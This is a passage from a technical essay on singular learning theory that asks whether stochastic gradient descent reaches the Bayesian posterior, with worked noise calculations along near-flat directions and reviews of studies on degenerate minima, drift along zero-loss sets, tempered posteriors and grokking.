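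The free energy formula still assumes large n with a fixed effective loss. In single-pass training, more data means more steps, which changes R and therefore L_R. With a sloppy spectrum, each increase in n would settle more directions and raise λ_R again, so λ_R might never stay constant long enough for the asymptotic formula to apply.

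## Does gradient descent reach the distribution the theory assumes?

Gradient descent does not generally reach the posterior, and the gap is largest along near-flat directions. Levine notes that singular learning theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. It would still describe training if the endpoints of many runs were distributed like the posterior. That requires the right kind of noise and enough time, and training usually provides neither along near-flat directions.

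### How noise spreads along one direction

Take a direction with curvature h whose best position is zero. One step of SGD changes the position s to (1 − ηh)s + ηξ, where ξ is the random error in the minibatch gradient. If many runs start from the same point and ξ has variance v, the variance of their positions after training time τ is very nearly

(ηv/2h) × (1 − exp(−2hτ)).

The variance grows in proportion to τ at first and levels off only after a time of order 1/h, so a direction that has not settled has not reached its final variance either.

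Ignoring the prior, the posterior's variance along the same direction is 1/(nh), where n is the number of training examples. The final variance ηv/(2h) matches this in every direction if the noise variance v is always 2/(ηn). Langevin sampling, the noisy gradient descent that researchers use to estimate learning coefficients, adds noise of this kind, equal in all directions. Minibatch noise instead has a variance of about h/B near a good fit, where B is the number of examples in each minibatch, so h cancels and the final variance is η/(2B) regardless of the curvature.

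For example, suppose a network trains on 50,000 images for 100,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 and minibatches of 100, so that τ = 10,000. These are the standard deviations of its position:

| Curvature h | Posterior | Langevin noise after training | Minibatch noise after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.021 |
| 0.000001 | 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.003 |

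Along the flattest direction, Langevin noise covers about a seventh of the posterior's width in this time, and minibatch noise covers less than a thousandth. Differences in the starting weights barely shrink along this direction, so they would account for nearly all the variation between trained networks.

The table probably overstates the minibatch noise. Most training on a fixed dataset uses each example once per epoch, so if one minibatch pushes the weights too far one way, the rest of the epoch tends to push them back. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated that for a quadratic loss this effect makes no difference above a certain curvature but considerably reduces the spread of the weights in flatter directions. The crossover should come roughly where one epoch is just long enough for the weights to settle along a direction.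 In the example, an epoch adds 50 to τ, so the crossover should be near h = 0.02, which is above all three curvatures in the table.

Making the noise very weak doesn't remove the difference between training and the posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the result depends on the order in which noise is taken to zero and training time to infinity. For the loss ½(ab − 1)², whose minima form a level valley, noiseless training stays at the point where it first reaches the valley floor. With even a little Langevin noise, a long enough run wanders along the floor until its position no longer depends on where it started. The low-noise posterior describes this long noisy run, but a nearly noiseless run of ordinary length resembles noiseless training.

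Langevin sampling can also fail because a computer must take finite steps. On the loss b⁴, a step of size η overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it whenever b² is above 1/(2η). *From Global to Local* (2025) describes this as a general problem for losses with degenerate minima, since the slope away from them often grows too quickly for a fixed step size. The sampler can still give useful information about the neighborhood of a trained network.

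### Landscapes that trap SGD

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, compared SGD with the posterior on losses simple enough to plot. Their models multiply an input by Q(w), a polynomial in one or two weights. The labels are random with mean zero, so the best value of Q is zero and the average loss rises in proportion to Q².

The first loss, (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴, has a quadratic minimum at −w₀ with learning coefficient ½ and a quartic minimum at w₀ with learning coefficient ¼. The posterior therefore increasingly favors the quartic minimum. With w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate of 0.01 and minibatches of 20, almost all of 10,000 SGD runs were also at the quartic minimum within 500 steps.

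This agreement may have more to do with the learning rate than with degeneracy. Corlouer and Macé define the loss as half the squared error, which gives a curvature of 168 at the quadratic minimum. That is below the stability limit 2/η of 200, but about one minibatch in four has a curvature above the limit. Runs escaped the minimum only when it was sharp enough and the learning rate was above about 0.007. Sharpness also mattered more than the height of the barrier between the minima.

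When both minima were degenerate, as in (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶, no run escaped from the quartic minimum to the flatter one, even with momentum. The posterior eventually favors the flatter minimum, but the learning coefficients are ¼ and ⅙, so the odds in its favor grow only as n^(1/12), where n is the amount of data. A tenfold increase in the odds takes a trillion times as much data.

Corlouer and Macé also compared two losses with two weights:

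- (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², on which SGD moved toward the most degenerate point;
- (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, on which it got stuck.

Both losses are zero along the line w₁ = 0 and are most degenerate at the origin. Corlouer and Macé started 1,000 runs on the line. On the first loss, the runs zigzagged toward the origin and slowed as they approached it. After 5,000 steps they had not reached it, and their distribution still differed from the posterior. On the second loss, the runs stayed at a constant distance from the origin.

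The slope of Q explains the difference. For the first loss, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁, which has a slope of w₂² across the line. The random labels therefore push the weights off the line, and from there the loss slopes down toward the origin. For the second, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², which has no slope anywhere on the line, so every minibatch gradient is zero there and SGD can't move. Corlouer and Macé show that for models of this kind, the noise near a minimum is proportional to the Hessian and vanishes along exactly flat directions.

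On the second loss, the origin has only a weak advantage under the posterior. The learning coefficient is ¼ along the whole line, including the origin, so the advantage comes only from the origin's higher multiplicity and grows as log n. (On the first loss, the coefficient falls from ½ on the line to ⅓ at the origin.) Still, these runs stayed exactly at their starting points, which have no effect on the posterior.

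Random errors in the labels matter for larger models too. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn a target matrix one component at a time. If the labels are exact, the gradient noise along a component peaks before the network has fully learned it, at the halfway point in two-layer networks, and then falls to zero. In the theory, every run ends at the same component strength as a run without gradient noise.

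If the labels contain random errors, the final strengths form a narrow bell curve that is approximately a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with loss, as it does in the posterior. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that even this curve would shrink to a point if training ran long enough. Noise slowed learning but did not change the order in which the networks learned the components. Their calculation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, so it leaves out the near-flat directions that come from sloppy data.

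### Slow drift along a zero-loss set

Label noise can also move a network along an exactly flat direction. In the valley ½(ab − 1)², suppose the training label is 1 plus a random error with variance σ², redrawn at each step. As before, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r², where r is now the network's error on the noisy label. On the valley floor, r² averages about σ², so a² − b² shrinks roughly as exp(−η²σ²T) over T steps.

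With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, a run near (1, 1) settles across the valley in about 50 steps but takes about 10,000 to move along the floor. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) proves more generally that SGD reaches the set of minima in about 1/η steps and then drifts along it for about 1/η² steps, toward places where the surrounding curvature is smaller.

The theorem assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction leading away from the set of minima, and that the learning rate η is very small. Near-flat directions meet the first condition, but they require a much smaller learning rate to meet the second. The network takes about 1/(ηh) steps to settle in a direction with curvature h. If h is smaller than η, this is longer than the roughly 1/η² steps it takes to drift along the minima. With h = 0.000001 and η = 0.01, settling takes about 100 million steps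 and drifting takes about 10,000. The network would therefore drift along the minima long before it had settled in the near-flat direction, whereas the theorem assumes that it settles first.

The drift doesn't lead to the posterior either. With label noise, every run in the valley of positive weights ends near (1, 1), but the posterior under a uniform prior stays spread along the valley floor, however much data there is. Its density at (2, ½) is still 69 percent of its density at (1, 1), because the valley is only slightly narrower at (2, ½).

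Langevin noise favors degenerate points. A commenter on the forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* doubted that the theory would apply to real networks, because no known mechanism would draw SGD toward points where several low-loss regions cross. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes such a mechanism for noise that is equal in all directions.

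On the loss a²b², whose zero-loss set is a cross, a training run on one arm moves randomly but is also pulled toward the center with a strength inversely proportional to its distance from it. Once the run reaches the center, it stays there. On more general losses, runs should move through increasingly degenerate parts of the zero-loss set, with degeneracy ranked by learning coefficient and multiplicity.

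Larsson identifies this limiting motion but doesn't prove that the full process converges to it. The method also doesn't extend directly to noise proportional to the Hessian. It describes movement among exact minima, so whether near-minima behave the same way is an open question. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) say in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that almost nothing is known about equations of this type when the loss has many valleys or when many directions receive no noise.

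### Fast equilibrium within one region

The best evidence that SGD can reach an equilibrium comes from networks with normalization layers. These layers rescale the signals inside a network, so multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so each update changes them by a larger proportion. In the long run, the effective learning rate is about √(ηc), where η is the learning rate and c is the decay coefficient. If the number of steps needed to drift along the minima is one over the square of the effective learning rate, drifting should take about 1/(ηc) steps here.

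*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) proves that the weights reach an equilibrium in about this time, apart from logarithmic factors. For the earlier weight-decay example (ηc = 0.00003), that is about 33,000 steps, well within a long training run. However, the theorem is for SGD, not AdamW.

Older estimates of the time to equilibrium grew exponentially as ηc shrank. The new estimate is much shorter because it covers only the region where a run begins. Moving between regions can still take exponentially long, so Li, Wang and Wang call the equilibrium "both local in space and temporary in time".

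They tested this with a network of 1,786 weights and 1,280 MNIST images. They trained it 15 times from each of two starting points, for 800,000 steps per run, with 1/(ηc) about 1,000. The spread among runs from the same starting point leveled off, but the two groups of runs stayed far apart. Early in training, averaging the weights of the 15 runs in a group lowered the loss. This stopped helping after a few thousand steps, which suggests the runs had spread over a curved set of minima.

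The result is good evidence that a network doesn't always stay where it first reached low loss. With enough steps, noise and weight decay can erase the effect of its starting position within a region. But the equilibrium depends on both the loss and the structure of the noise, and the theorem doesn't show that it is the posterior.

It also holds only as ηc approaches zero for a fixed loss. Taking 1/(ηc) steps at an effective learning rate of √(ηc) gives an effective training time of 1/√(ηc), or about 180 in the example. Directions with curvature well below 1/180, measured after scaling the weight vector to length 1, would not have settled by then.

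### The case for a tempered posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) presented early experimental evidence for agreement between SGD and the Bayesian posterior, comparing functions instead of weights. For a range of architectures and datasets, they measured how often SGD found a particular function that fits the training data. They estimated that function's posterior probability with Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks with random weights. The two probabilities were closely correlated.

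This doesn't mean the weights follow the posterior. A function here is a set of answers on particular inputs, so two networks far apart along a near-flat direction can count as the same function.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to derive the relationship between SGD and the posterior by treating training as diffusion through a porous medium, like water seeping through soil. The low-loss weights are the pores. In open space, a random walker's typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time. In a porous medium it grows more slowly, as time to the power 1/d, where d is a number above 2 called the walk dimension. Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose

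d = 2λ/dₛ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient and dₛ, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly the process reaches new low-loss weights. For a language model with a million parameters, they estimated λ at 32 and dₛ at about 21, so d is about 3. Training for 1,000 times as many steps would then move the weights only about 10 times as far.

If the process reaches a steady state within a region, its distribution there is proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the average loss and D is an effective diffusion coefficient that depends on λ and dₛ. The data contribute a factor of exp(−nL) to the posterior, so raising the SGD distribution to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. This rescaling, called tempering, corrects for how easily SGD can reach each part of the landscape.

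The derivation assumes large minibatches, a small learning rate, a steady state, and a learning coefficient that is roughly constant within each region. It also assumes that the noise is equal in all directions, which is the most doubtful assumption for near-flat directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian and show that the difference between it and equal noise shrinks as the learning rate falls or the minibatches grow. But all the noise vanishes in that limit, and a direction with a millionth of another's curvature still receives a millionth of its noise variance. The proof therefore doesn't justify treating the two directions alike.

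Researchers tested the predicted distribution by training a small network from 500 random starts to separate two crescents of points. They used Langevin sampling to approximate the posterior and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than posterior samples did, but after tempering the two distributions were almost identical.

This test is weak for three reasons. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the length scale used to calculate D by how well the resulting distribution fitted the SGD runs. They started the sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest losses and learning coefficients, so it was unlikely to find any region that SGD had missed. And each run had only 800 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, giving a training time of 8, which is too short for directions with curvatures well below 0.1 to settle.

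The prediction of slow movement also fitted several larger networks very closely. But for the image classifiers, the final stretch of SGD lasted 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. That is a training time (steps times learning rate) of only 0.02, far too short to show a steady state. In separate experiments on MNIST, the learning coefficient correlated strongly with how far the weights moved under SGD, but not under Adam.

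### Predicting when a network switches solutions

Free energy ranks solutions but doesn't predict how long training takes to move from one to another. In grokking, for example, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns a rule that works on held-out ones. The late shift to the correct grammar rule is similar.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether Arrhenius's law from chemistry predicts the delay. Under this law, the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on its energy barrier. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with the difference in free energy before and after the switch.

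In the first experiment, 500 small networks learned to add numbers modulo 53 from 40 percent of the possible pairs, and 168 of them grokked. Across these runs, the logarithm of the grokking delay changed with free energy in the expected direction, but a straight line fit the data poorly. The second experiment used 60 tiny networks that store more features than they have dimensions and go through several switches during training. The slope had the opposite sign in this experiment, and it reversed again when the switches were detected with a different method. Lakkapragada calls this result inconclusive.

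A poor fit is not surprising, because the difference in free energy between two solutions does not determine the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

The estimated learning coefficients may be another source of error. Lakkapragada also fitted polynomials to inputs between −1 and 1, where the exact coefficient should be about half the degree. The estimates were lower, and narrower ranges of inputs lowered them further. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different polynomials can agree on a limited range. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A likelier explanation is that polynomial fits are sloppy, since near-flat directions add almost nothing to the estimate. (From degree 500 on, the 500 data points also leave some directions exactly flat.)

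In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derive learning coefficients for two-layer networks that learn addition modulo p and whose hidden units square their inputs, but they do not try to predict the grokking delay. In the general case, each unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient until the network has enough units to represent every possible function of this type. Each unit has 3p weights, and the formula subtracts one for the exactly flat rescaling direction before halving.

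The solution that generalizes has a lower coefficient than the one that memorizes, so the posterior gives it more probability when their losses are about equal. During training, the estimated coefficient also tracked when networks began to generalize. The theory therefore ranked the two solutions correctly in this model.

Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing of the switch to training dynamics, and they don't treat training steps as extra data. The dataset doesn't change during a grokking run, so the posterior doesn't either. The posterior can give more weight to the general rule from the first step, even while the network keeps memorizing for thousands more steps.
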